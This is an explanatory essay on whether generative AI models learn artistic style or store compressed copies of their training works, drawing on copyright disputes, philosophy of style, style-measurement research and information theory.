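# Do generative AI models learn artistic style or compress the art they are trained on?

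## What do the two descriptions of generative models claim?

Generative models are programs that produce new images, text or sound after being trained on a very large number of examples. Some, such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, can draw a subject in the style of a particular artist. People disagree about what these programs do with the art they are trained on. According to the learner description, training extracts general patterns from the examples, including style, much as a person learns from seeing art. According to the compressor description, training stores the works themselves in reduced form, so every output is a distorted copy of one work or a mixture of several. In both descriptions, style means the recurring features of form by which people recognize work as that of a particular artist or school.

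### One illustrator's style

In late 2022 Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of works. The technology writer Andy Baio (2022) reported in *Invasive Diffusion* that the training took about two and a half hours and cost less than two dollars. Kalu then published the model for anyone to use. A user could type "illustration of a princess in the forest, holliemengert artstyle" and get a new picture that looked something like Mengert's work.

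Both descriptions can account for the princess. On the learner description, Stable Diffusion could already draw princesses and forests because Stability AI had trained it on billions of captioned pictures. When Kalu trained it on the 32 illustrations, it learned the features that Mengert's pictures share, such as her colors and the texture of her brushwork. It then combined those features with the familiar subject in the prompt. On the compressor description, Kalu compressed the 32 illustrations, with some loss, into a file that already held a great many pictures. In response to the prompt, the model retrieved pieces of Mengert's work and blended them with other people's pictures of princesses and forests.

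Kalu himself argued that the model learns. He told Baio that it does not store the original images, since more than 100 terabytes of pictures went into a 4-gigabyte file, and that the result is not a collage. He said it was more like "trying to recall a vivid memory from your past", an odd comparison for his purpose, since a vivid memory is usually of some particular thing. His argument from size applies only to the billions of pictures used to train the original Stable Diffusion. Thirty-two pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, the size Baio used when he fine-tuned the program on photographs of himself, take up about 25 megabytes uncompressed and would easily fit in 4 gigabytes. This does not prove that the file holds them, but its size cannot rule it out.

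Mengert thought the model could mimic brush textures and pick up some colors and shapes, which she called the most surface-level part of art. She didn't see any of the decisions she would have made in its characters. Her assessment is compatible with both descriptions, since either a learner with a partial grasp of a style or a compressor that reshuffles surfaces could produce such images.

### How the programs work

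Both descriptions start from the same training procedure. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a U.S. Copyright Office study of how developers use copyrighted works, explains it roughly as follows. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The developer runs a collection of works, the training set, through the model, measures how far each output is from the expected one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model performs the task well, and the weights are all that remains of the training set inside it.

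Most image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise. The developer adds random specks to a captioned picture, and the model has to predict what was added. A model that can predict the noise can also subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, which is the user's description of the picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

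A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly picking a probable token and adding it to the text. The Copyright Office gives the example of the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, cut off after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of". Many readers can supply "foolishness" because they remember the book, while others can infer that the next word is the opposite of "wisdom". A model may arrive at the word in either way, and we can't tell which from the word alone.

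The two routes are called memorization and generalization. A model has memorized a work when its weights encode the work closely enough to reproduce it exactly or nearly so. It generalizes when its outputs fit the patterns of the training set without reproducing particular items.

### The learner description

The AI companies set out the learner description most fully in 2023, when the Copyright Office invited comments on generative AI. OpenAI wrote that its "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from" (quoted in Alex Reisner, *AI's Memorization Crisis*, The Atlantic, 2026). Google said that the model contains "no copy of the training data", whether text, images or anything else. According to the Copyright Office, OpenAI also said that weights are just "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships among tokens, and it attributed the contrary view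 to a misperception of the technology.

The companies also compared their programs with people. In a passage reproduced on Downes.ca, Google likened training to reading a book and learning its facts and ideas. Meta told the Office that training resembles human learning and, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, described it as extracting statistical information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended a "right to learn" from books and articles. The AI Incident Database reprints a reply to a lawsuit that artists brought against Stability AI. According to the reply, the image program acquires knowledge of "aesthetic choices, styles and perspectives" and applies it to an image that has never existed before, without cutting and pasting.

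These statements contain two separate claims, that the weights hold no copies and that training resembles the way people learn. The first could be true and the second false if a model stored only abstractions but learned them in a way that no person does. OpenAI qualified the first claim when it acknowledged to the Copyright Office that a model can on rare occasions output a training passage word for word, which it called "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited research estimating that one language model had memorized about one percent of its training data. The Office replied that one percent of an enormous training set may not be trivial.

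### The compressor description

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI and two other companies that offered image generators. In their complaint, an exhibit in Justia's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023), they allege that Stable Diffusion holds its training images as "compressed copies" and is "merely a complex collage tool". They add that "learning" is only a metaphor for a process that bears very little similarity to human learning.

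The artists argue that during training the program records how added noise changes each picture, and so finds and stores the steps that lead back from noise to that picture. Because the reconstruction is slightly imperfect, they say this is lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, so that only an approximation can be recovered. MP3 files do this to music and JPEG files to photographs. The artists cite a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues, who added noise to two photographs of faces, blended the noisy versions, and had a diffusion model remove the noise from the blend, which produced a single convincing face. The artists call the noisy versions compressed copies, although each is as large as the original photograph. They conclude from the experiment that Stable Diffusion handles every request the same way, using the prompt to select stored images by their captions and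 then blending them. Matthew Butterick, one of the artists' lawyers, wrote in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* that, in copyright terms, diffusion is "no different than an MP3 or JPEG".

The argument has two larger weaknesses. According to the Copyright Office, every training picture adjusts the same shared weights rather than being stored as a separate sequence. Ho's team also gave their program both photographs, whereas an ordinary user supplies only words and the program starts from random noise. The demonstration shows that a diffusion model can blend two pictures it is given, but the dispute is over whether it also blends stored pictures whenever it generates an image.

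The artists' description got support from Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive of Stability AI, who said in a 2022 interview that the company had taken 100,000 gigabytes of images and "compressed it to a two-gigabyte file" that could re-create any of them. Kalu offered much the same figures as proof that the model stores nothing.

By 2026 the press had taken up the idea that generative models compress their training data, which Ted Chiang had popularized with his essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. Reisner argued in The Atlantic that AI "stores information and accesses it" and does not absorb it as a mind does, citing experiments in which researchers extracted long passages of books from language models. He no longer claimed that models make collages, at least in the cut-and-paste sense, but still held that they store the works they are trained on. One of his illustrations pairs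 a graphite drawing by Ortiz with a strikingly similar image from Stability's Reimagine XL, from which he infers that the model had stored elements of the drawing. The pair is poor evidence for that because Reimagine XL makes variations on a picture that the user uploads, so the likeness may come from the uploaded picture.

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, law professor Matthew Sag argues that calling training "compression" is technically accurate but thoroughly misleading, because "abstraction" or "learning" would be equally valid and the label doesn't indicate how much detail survives. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of information from every song, whereas memorization is uneven and hard to predict. Sag quotes a 2025 hearing in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit against the developer of the Claude models, in which a speaker explaining the view of the plaintiffs' expert compared training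 to making a ZIP file and losing some of the contents. ZIP files lose nothing, which suggests that people use the comparison loosely.

### Training, weights and credit

Part of the disagreement comes from answering one question with facts about another. The two sides mostly agree on what happens in training but call it by different names. The Princeton paper *I am, myself, a lossy compression* attributes both a model's ability to approximately reconstruct its training data and its ability to generalize to lossy compression. If this is right, "it compresses" and "it learns" can both be true of the same model.

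The stock phrases do not settle the factual question of what a model's weights contain. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Copyright Office cites, point out that the patterns in a model can be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between". A pattern that is specific enough is the memorized work itself, so a company can truthfully say that its model holds only patterns even if those patterns include a whole poem. Weights can hold a copy even though they are numbers, since a JPEG is also a list of numbers, the strengths of a set of waves that add up to the picture. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI and Meta, told Reisner that he is unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for making a copy on request. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that the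 court in the artists' case at first rejected the theory of compressed copies because the complaint left unclear whether Stable Diffusion held actual copies.

Who deserves credit, meaning acknowledgment or payment, is a moral and legal question that no one can answer by inspecting the weights alone. One reader who commented under Baio's article granted that the model stores no images but still wanted the artists paid, because nobody could have built the model without their work. Conversely, storing a work doesn't automatically create a debt. Researchers have extracted nearly all of *Frankenstein* from a Claude model, but Mary Shelley's copyright expired long ago. Credit can also be unwelcome. Kalu said he had put Mengert's name on his model so as not to obscure her influence, but the use of her name was what she minded most, and he renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion.

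### Three tests

The most direct test is whether anyone can recover a particular training work from the model. In their complaint, the artists claim that the program can produce a copy of any of its training images at any time. The companies' 2023 statements imply that nobody should be able to do this, except in rare accidents. Experimenters have to decide how close a copy must be and make sure that the prompt did not supply the work. If the model produces a copy that the prompt did not supply, the Copyright Office reasons, the work must exist in some form in the weights. A recovered copy is evidence about that one work and, as Sag notes, does not prove that the model has memorized everything else to a similar degree. A failed attempt may only mean that nobody found the right prompt or that a filter blocked the result. The useful findings are therefore how many works can be recovered and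 which ones.

Recovering training images from a model reveals little about its ordinary outputs, which the artists concede will rarely closely match any one training image. They maintain that each output still derives from particular images because no other visual information enters the system, but this does not follow. A model can learn the number of fingers on a human hand, an example Adobe gave the Copyright Office, from pictures of hands in general without relying on any particular one.

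The test of dependence is therefore whether an output would have been different if a certain work, or all of one artist's works, had been missing from the training set. Researchers call this experiment leave-one-out removal. If the compressor description is right, a given picture should depend heavily on a few works and change visibly when they are removed. If the learner description is right, influence should be spread so thinly that removing any single work changes almost nothing. The result also depends on how much is removed. If Kalu had left out all 32 of Mengert's pictures, nobody on either side would expect his fine-tuned model to produce her style on request. If he had left out one, the compressor description implies that the outputs would lose whatever pieces of that drawing had been appearing in them, while the learner description implies that the remaining 31 would produce nearly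 the same style.

The last test is whether a model can go beyond its examples. The artists say it cannot, and give the prompt "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream" as an example. All the dogs that Stable Diffusion drew seemed to have caps, but only one seemed to be eating ice cream, and two seemed to be eating meat. The artists say this is because the training set probably had no picture combining all three, and that a human illustrator could easily draw one. Yet one dog did have both the cap and the ice cream, and by the artists' own reasoning the model probably had no such picture to copy.

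If the learner description is right, models should correctly combine more things that never appeared together in the training set. A new picture alone is not evidence against the compressor description, because a blend of stored pictures would also match none of them, as the artists themselves say. A picture would count against that description if it followed the patterns of the examples and no mixing of their pieces could produce it.

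Comparing a model to an artist is a stronger claim still, since some artists develop a style that nobody showed them. The companies' narrower claim, that training yields abstractions, does not imply that models can do this. A model might draw a convincing princess in Mengert's style that isn't derived from any single picture of hers, yet be unable to develop such a style without her pictures.

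## What is an artist's style, and how does a model come to produce it?

Hollie Mengert told Baio, in *Invasive Diffusion*, that Kalu's model "isn't actually mimicking my style". In *Elements of Style*, a law journal article about copyright and image generators, Sobel (2024) compared four of Mengert's illustrations with four of the model's outputs and called the results striking because the pictures share an overall look despite different compositions. Mengert and Sobel mean different things by style, and philosophers disagree in much the same way. Some think style is in the works, where a trained eye can find it, while others think it is whatever in the artist explains why her works turn out as they do.

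### Style as a feature of works

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1975) argued in *The Status of Style* that style can include what is said as well as how it is said. For example, if one historian describes a period through its battles and another through its social changes, they differ in style even when their sentences are alike. He also argued that style depends on features of the work, "whether or not the artist chose or is even aware of them".

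For Goodman, a feature of a work is stylistic only if it helps show who made the work, or when or where, and belongs to what the work depicts, expresses or displays as a sample. A tailor's swatch, for instance, is a sample of a cloth's color and texture but not of its size or shape. The chemistry of a pigment can identify a painter without being part of the painter's style. Similarly, a novelist might start the second word of a sentence with a consonant more often than other writers do. A statistician could use this habit to identify the novels, but it isn't part of the novelist's style because the novels don't display it to a reader. Goodman added that people usually grasp a style without being able to break it into parts. They show that they have grasped it by sorting works correctly.

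This definition leaves out choice and awareness, so a machine could have its own style if its pictures shared features that mark them as its products. Goodman accepted that even a sunrise could be in Mandalay style. He also allowed that one author's work can be in the style of another, so the princess from Kalu's model would be in Mengert's style if it had the right features, regardless of what made it.

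Sobel also looks for style in the works, but he ties it to a person. He defines it as the cumulative effect of a particular artist's many expressive choices. Painting in watercolor is not a style, though it may be part of one. People can see that the *Mona Lisa* and Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* differ in style without knowing the words "sfumato" or "pointillism." By this definition, a machine that makes no choices has no style of its own, unless the choices of its users or developers count, but it can still reproduce the effect of someone else's choices. Sobel thinks image generators are especially good at this because they pick up resemblances that people find hard to put into words. He thinks courts struggle with these resemblances for the same reason.

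### Style as a feature of the artist

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim separated general style from individual style. General styles, such as Rococo or the style of Giotto's school, are historians' classifications. *Personal Style and Artistic Style* (Riggle, 2015) explains that, in Wollheim's distinction, a general style is just a set of features, while an individual style is something in the artist's psychology that explains the features. The encyclopedia entry *Art, Style and Genre in* (Davies, 2005) gives Wollheim's reason, which is that when a critic explains a detail of a picture by the painter's style, that style must be something that helped cause the detail.

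Wollheim thought that a painter's individual style has three parts: concepts that let her treat things like outlines and shading as resources, rules for using them, and a disposition to follow those rules. Riggle imagines a painter who avoids outlines, keeps the light uniform and sticks to earth tones, all to follow a higher rule that the canvas should be simple and clean. Wollheim also held that a painter's style consists partly of motor habits and motor memory, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artistic style* (1998).

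If Wollheim is right, a model can produce a Rococo picture as well as anyone can, because a picture needs only the right features to be Rococo. Producing a picture in Mengert's individual style is harder, because a picture could have every feature of her work and still come from a different process. A trained model has stable dispositions that explain its outputs, so a defender of machine style could say that it meets part of Wollheim's definition. Riggle's objection to Wollheim weakens that defense. In his example, a student learns to paint in a thousand ways, none of which appeals to him as his own. The student has the concepts and rules but no individual style. An image generator that paints like Van Gogh or Thomas Kinkade, depending on the prompt, is in much the same position.

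Riggle argues that the student lacks an ideal for his work. In *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, Hopkins and Riggle (2021) develop this into a theory in which a work is in an artist's individual style if it expresses her conception of artistic excellence, which may become definite only as she works. They leave open whether a computer can have a style, and suggest that people who find style in nonhuman work may be extending an idea that depends on human agency. Their theory fits Mengert's complaint well. She told Baio that she prides herself on authentic expressions, appealing design and relatable characters, and she found these missing from the outputs.

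Hopkins and Riggle allow that other people can work in an artist's style. But a work can express only what shaped its making, and Mengert's ideals shaped the princess only through 32 illustrations and a set of weights. Hopkins and Riggle's theory leaves open whether that is enough.

The philosopher Arthur Danto took a stricter view. He held that a forgery has no style, even if nobody can tell it from the original, because it imitates a style while the original expresses a self. If he is right, examining pictures could never show that a machine has a style. But the dispute between learning and compression is about what training extracts from the works, so it depends on the features of the pictures. We would still need to explain how a model could imitate a style perfectly without a self to express.

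### Measuring style by computer

Goodman's sorting test is easy to turn into a program. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) collected about 91,000 paintings from the website WikiArt by 372 artists, with at least 100 works by each. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each painting into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier to name the artist from those numbers. The classifier named the right artist for 72.8 percent of the paintings held back for testing, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing.

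A style shows across a body of work, so the researchers had the program classify sets of pictures. It attributed a set to an artist only if it assigned at least half of the pictures to that artist. With this rule, it identified 89.3 percent of the artists. It failed on painters such as Palma il Giovane, whose work is hard to tell from that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

The researchers also wanted a result that an artist could explain to a jury. Their other method, TagMatch, labels each picture with verbal tags for features such as medium, color and composition, then searches for combinations of tags that only one artist has. It picked the right artist 61.6 percent of the time and included the right one in its top five guesses 82.5 percent of the time. The tags can be dubious. One of those for Frans Hals's *The Laughing Cavalier* is "simple colors", although the man's sleeve is brightly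 embroidered.

Moayeri and colleagues call the collection and the two methods together ArtSavant. In 2024 they prompted three popular image generators with the artists' names and used ArtSavant to analyze the outputs. They found possible copying of style for 20.2 percent of the 372 artists and were somewhat surprised that the share was so low for such prolific painters.

The figure can leave out artists whom the models sometimes imitate, because under the voting rule a generator that captured a painter's style in 40 percent of its pictures would not count as copying it. The program also cannot detect copies of a painter whose real works it fails to recognize, and the researchers used only simple prompts. A classifier may rely on properties that Goodman would not call stylistic, such as the way a museum photographs its paintings, and a generated picture might lack these even if it matched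 the painter's style perfectly. The classifier could also overcount copying by assigning a generic Impressionist picture to the Impressionist whose work it most resembles. The number dates from 2024, and the researchers expected copying to become more common as models improved.

Another way to measure style is to compare pictures directly. Moayeri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 works by Van Gogh and scored how similar each result was to the real painting. Most scores were below 0.75, far from a duplicate, but elements of his style kept appearing. The score combines style with subject and layout, so it cannot show how close the styles are.

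A style descriptor is a list of numbers that represents a picture's style and leaves out most of its other content. In the mid-2010s, Leon Gatys and colleagues built an influential one by running a painting through an object-recognition network, whose inner units respond to visual features such as a color or a curved edge. For each pair of features, they multiplied the strengths of the two responses at every point of the picture and added up the products. The totals can show that yellow tends to appear with short curved strokes, but not where in the picture this happens. More recent descriptors come from networks trained on pictures with style labels, so that pictures with the same label get similar lists. Researchers can use a descriptor to compare Mengert's work with an imitation even if she is missing from the reference collection, whereas they would have to retrain a classifier to include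 her. But the comparison gives only a degree of similarity, so someone still has to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as the same style.

### From a name to a look

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, learned to connect an artist's name with a look, starting from the captions on their training pictures. These pictures came from LAION, a public collection of 5.85 billion pictures paired with text from the web. Hardly anyone wrote the captions to explain a style. A shop that sells a poster of *The Starry Night* mentions Van Gogh because customers search for him.

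A text encoder then converts each caption into numbers. The early versions used the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pictures with their captions. For each batch of pairs, OpenAI adjusted the weights to move each picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. The numbers for captions that mention Van Gogh were therefore already related to those for pictures that look like his before Stability AI began training its image generator.

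The encoder's output enters the image network through a mechanism called cross-attention. The network works on a small grid of numbers that stands for the picture. At each position in the grid, it computes a query, a list of numbers that depends on what is there so far. For each token of the caption it computes two more lists, a key and a value. The better a position's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the network adds at that position. For position i and token j, the token's share is

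share(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ measures how strongly the query and key match, d is the length of these lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens, so the shares at each position add up to one. If the prompt asks for a wheat field by Van Gogh, the token "wheat" can dominate where the field is, while his name affects the whole picture.

Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. Suppose the network has to predict the noise in a picture with Van Gogh's name in the caption. When the noise is heavy, many clean pictures could match the noisy one. If the network favors thick, curved strokes when the name is present, its error falls on average, so training strengthens that tendency. Subjects vary from one painting to the next, so the reduction in error comes mostly from recurring features. Any recurring feature can contribute, including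 subject matter. If an artist paints only women in cafés, the name will bring up cafés too, which Goodman would accept as part of the style. He would not accept a literal signature, but early image generators often put a scrawl resembling one in the corner of a picture.

When someone uses the model, a step called guidance amplifies the effect of the name. During training the developer blanks out some of the captions, so that the network can also predict noise without one. At each step of making a picture, the program predicts the noise with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

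guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A typical value of w in Stable Diffusion is 7.5. If the network predicts 0.20 at some point without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the program uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. The resulting picture can be more typical of the artist than the artist's own pictures, somewhat like a caricature. Too much guidance also makes colors garish and contrasts harsh.

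Much of the connection between an artist's name and a style can lie outside the image network, as a change to Stable Diffusion's text encoder showed. Version 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022, used a new encoder from a different training run. Users complained that artists' names had much less effect, and Sobel writes that the developers had made it harder to imitate specific artists.

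The program never looks up a picture by its caption during this process, although its weights may still hold near-copies of some works. Sobel thinks it is pointless to argue over whether such a program is a collage machine. A collage of recolored photocopies is still a collage, so it is no defense that the outputs are merely similar to the training pictures. The critics, however, cannot say exactly how mechanical copying differs from what an art student does in a museum. For Sobel, a generator clearly reproduces something from its training pictures, and the important question is what it reproduces. He is right that inspecting the machinery will not settle the meaning of "collage". But whether an output draws on a few particular pictures or on what hundreds of them have in common is still a question of fact, and one clue is how many pictures a model needs.

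### How many pictures it takes

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) estimates how many pictures of someone's face or art a model must be trained on before it can imitate them recognizably, which the researchers call the imitation threshold. They compared how often different artists and faces appear in a training set with how well the finished models imitate them, since training many copies of a model on different numbers of pictures by the same artist would be enormously expensive. Across three models and two training sets, the threshold was between 200 and 600 pictures, depending on the model and on whether it was imitating faces or art styles.

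The estimate compares different artists. An artist with 1,000 pictures in a training set is usually more famous than one with 50, and may also have a more uniform style or more followers, so the threshold for a particular artist could be higher or lower than the estimate. Baio's informal tests in 2022 also suggest that fame alone doesn't determine what a model can reproduce. Stable Diffusion drew an accurate Mickey Mouse but could not produce a recognizable Garfield, even though Garfield is also famous.

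Many artists are well above the threshold. Sobel cites Baio's analysis of 12 million of Stable Diffusion's training pictures, in which Thomas Kinkade was the most frequent artist, with 9,268 pictures. Only three of the top 25 artists were still alive. The living illustrator Iris Luckhaus found that 3,280 of her illustrations had been used in training. But a picture helps connect a name with a style only if its caption contains the name. If most of the captions for Luckhaus's work described only the scene, the pictures would have affected the model, but users couldn't get her style by putting her name in a prompt.

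The threshold fits the learner description somewhat better. A model that stored the works and mixed pieces of them should already have plenty to use from a dozen pictures by one artist, whereas a model that extracts what an artist's pictures have in common needs enough of them for the common features to stand out. The evidence is not decisive, because a lossy compressor with limited room would discard rare material first, and that might include the work of an artist with a dozen pictures among billions.

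### Adding a style with 32 pictures

Fine-tuning gets around the threshold. Kalu used DreamBooth, a method that Google researchers announced in August 2022. They said it could teach a model a new subject or style from as few as three to five pictures, but they withheld the code because they were worried about misuse. Eleven days later an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a version for Stable Diffusion.

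In DreamBooth, the user pairs each picture with a caption containing a label that the model has no strong associations with. Training then continues as before until prompts with that label produce the look the pictures share. With so few examples, every illustration the model generates can start to look like the new ones. To prevent this, the method can also train on pictures that the original model made from a general prompt such as "an illustration", so that the model keeps its other abilities.

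The 32 pictures Kalu used were enough partly because the original model could already draw, so the training only had to change how it drew when the label appeared. Another reason is that all the new material in the fine-tuning was Mengert's. In the original training set of about 2.3 billion pictures, an artist with 500 works would account for only one picture in 4.6 million.

The choice of pictures also mattered. Another Reddit user had already tried to fine-tune a model on Mengert's work, with lackluster results. Kalu, who did not know her work, refined the set of pictures and succeeded by the next day. Some of the pictures were commissions for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, which may reflect the client's taste as well as the illustrator's. The model picked up whatever these 32 pictures had in common, which may not be what Mengert, or someone familiar with all her work,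 would call her style.

Kalu used Mengert's name as the label, but almost any unusual string would have worked, because a fine-tuning label gets its meaning from the pictures the user supplies. A well-known painter's name, by contrast, already has associations from the original training set. Blocking artists' names in prompts can therefore achieve only so much, since someone who can fine-tune a model can call the style anything. According to Sobel, members of Microsoft's ethics team recommended blocking artists' names in the company's image generator, but the company did not adopt the idea.

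### Where the imitations failed

*A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (Asperti, George and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve image generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to newer systems such as Midjourney 6.1 and Flux 1.1 Pro, on painting styles from the past five centuries. Every model received the same 73 prompts, written with ChatGPT's help. A typical one asks for a winter landscape in the Flemish Renaissance style, with hunters and dogs in the snow and villagers skating in the distance. The prompt more or less describes Bruegel's *Hunters in the Snow* without naming him.

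The researchers kept 953 of the best pictures and asked members of the public to tell them apart from human work. People mistook even the strongest models' pictures for human work less than 30 percent of the time. The main problem was that the pictures were too sharp and precise for the periods they imitated, which the researchers call hyperrealism. The models also distorted anatomy and got the historical setting wrong. These failures remained even though the researchers had refined the prompts until ChatGPT could recognize the requested style in the results, and had dropped three of the fifteen models they first considered.

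Passing as human is a different test from matching a style, however. A picture with a six-fingered hand might still be convincingly Baroque, and a human painter could get the Baroque wrong. Asperti and colleagues separately rated how well the pictures followed the prompts, using their own team and a few volunteers. Most of their prompts asked for the style of a period or school, and only some named a particular painter, so the results are better evidence about general style than about individual style.

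Excessive sharpness across so many imitated styles also helps identify who or what made a picture, so under Goodman's definition it could count as the models' own period style, though one that users didn't request. It may come from strong guidance or from the large number of photographs in the training sets. If it comes from the photographs, the models were mixing features of photographs into their imitations of other kinds of pictures. A learner with habits could do that, and so could a compressor that blends its sources.

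## In what sense is training a form of compression?

The best-known argument that generative models compress their training data is about text. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a New Yorker essay published about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared the chatbot to a malfunctioning photocopier. Artists and journalists now make the same comparison for pictures, so it matters exactly what he claimed and how much of it the mathematics of compression supports.

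### Chiang's photocopier

In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy gave 14.13 for all of them. To save space, the machine compressed its scan by grouping patches that looked alike and storing one patch for each group, and it had put the three labels in one group. The copied numbers were sharp, so there was no smudge to warn the workers of the error.

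Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose Internet access forever and wants to keep the Web on a private server with only one percent of the space needed. An exact copy won't fit, so this person writes a program that finds and stores statistical regularities in the text. Nobody can search the server for a quotation, but it can answer a question with the gist of what the Web said. Chiang thinks a language model is much like this server. On this view, its false answers, or hallucinations, are compression artifacts like the repeated 14.13, because the program has discarded the original detail and fills the gap with something plausible.

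Chiang explains the chatbot's playfulness in a similar way. Software that restores a missing pixel in a photograph interpolates by averaging the neighboring pixels. If a user asks for an account of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, ChatGPT, in Chiang's view, produces text that lies between the two. He adds that the loss of detail makes the program look clever, because a chatbot that paraphrases seems like a student who has understood the material, while one that answered only in exact quotations would seem like a slightly better search engine.

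The same essay shows why compression need not mean storing copies. Suppose a file contains a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to compress it is probably to work out the rules and write a calculator program, which would contain none of the examples but could reproduce them all and solve any other problem too. Chiang accepted this in principle but doubted that language models had worked out such rules. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, got two-digit sums right nearly every time but five-digit ones only 10 percent of the time, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. Later models do such sums reliably, but his example still raises the right question about art, which is whether compression leaves the works in the model or only the rules behind them.

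### Better predictions make shorter codes

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the best code spends about −log₂ p bits on an item of probability p. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a model gives the next word a probability of one-half, recording that word takes one bit. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, recording it takes ten. For a whole text the costs add up:

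code length ≈ −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ given x₁) − log₂ p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) − …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens, and each probability is the model's prediction from the tokens before it.

Arithmetic coding comes very close to this length. The encoder starts with all the numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each symbol a stretch as wide as its probability. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the string "AIXI". The letter A gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45, and an I after it narrows this to the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the encoder writes a short binary number that falls inside the remaining stretch. A likely text leaves a wide stretch, so the number needs few digits. Anyone with the same model and the number can retrace the steps and recover the text exactly.

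Developers train a language model by minimizing its error, which is this same sum. Any training that improves the model's predictions therefore also shortens the codes it can produce, even if no one intends to compress anything. So Chiang was right that language models and compression are closely related.

Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress real files. The common program gzip reduces a one-gigabyte snapshot of Wikipedia to 32.3 percent of its size, while Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3 percent. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, which may have helped. But a model can also compress data well without containing it. Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text, yet it compressed patches of photographs to 48 percent of their size, compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG.

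The catch is that nobody can decode the 83-megabyte version of Wikipedia without Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes. The compressed file and the program together are 140 times as large as the original. Information theorists count both in what they call a two-part code:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(data given model) is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. Enlarging the model usually shortens the code for the data, but past some size it adds more bits to the model than it removes from the code. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and found that the model size with the lowest total depended on the amount of text.

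Developers of image generators release only the model, without the other part of the compressed data, the codes that would pick out particular works. Whether a work can be recovered therefore depends on how much of it training stored in the weights.

### A thousand coin flips

Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Recording each flip as a 0 or a 1 takes 1,000 bits. If we know that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, each head costs only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and each tail costs −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.322 bits. The whole record then takes

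900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 469 bits.

The reader of the record also needs to know the bias. About five bits are enough to record it, because 1,000 flips can't determine the bias much more finely than one part in 32 (roughly the square root of 1,000), and five bits can represent 32 values. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the original length.

In this example the five bits are the model, and the 469 bits are the data given the model. If we delete the 469 bits, the other five still summarize the flips, but we can't tell from them whether flip 412 was a tail. We can use them to simulate the coin and get new sequences with about 900 heads each. The chance that a given sequence matches the original exactly is about 1 in 2⁴⁶⁹.

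The 474 bits compress the flips themselves, while the five bits compress the distribution the flips came from, meaning all the sequences the coin could produce and how probable each one is. If an image generator were like the five bits, it would store what makes some pictures more likely than others but no record of any particular picture.

The coin also shows how a resemblance can mislead. A simulated sequence will match the original at about 82 percent of positions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so it looks like a slightly damaged copy, but any two sequences from this coin match about that often. Similarly, a generated picture may share its colors and brushwork with a particular illustration by Hollie Mengert only because both follow her general habits. To show that the model had copied that illustration, we would need the generated picture to match it more closely than her other pictures do.

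A real model has far more adjustable numbers than the single number that stores the coin's bias. If the coin model had 1,000 of them, training could set each to the result of one flip. The code for the data would shrink to nothing because the model would hold all the information and reproduce the original sequence every time. Ordinary training does not penalize this. The developer fixes the number of weights in advance, so the training error measures only the length of the code for the data.

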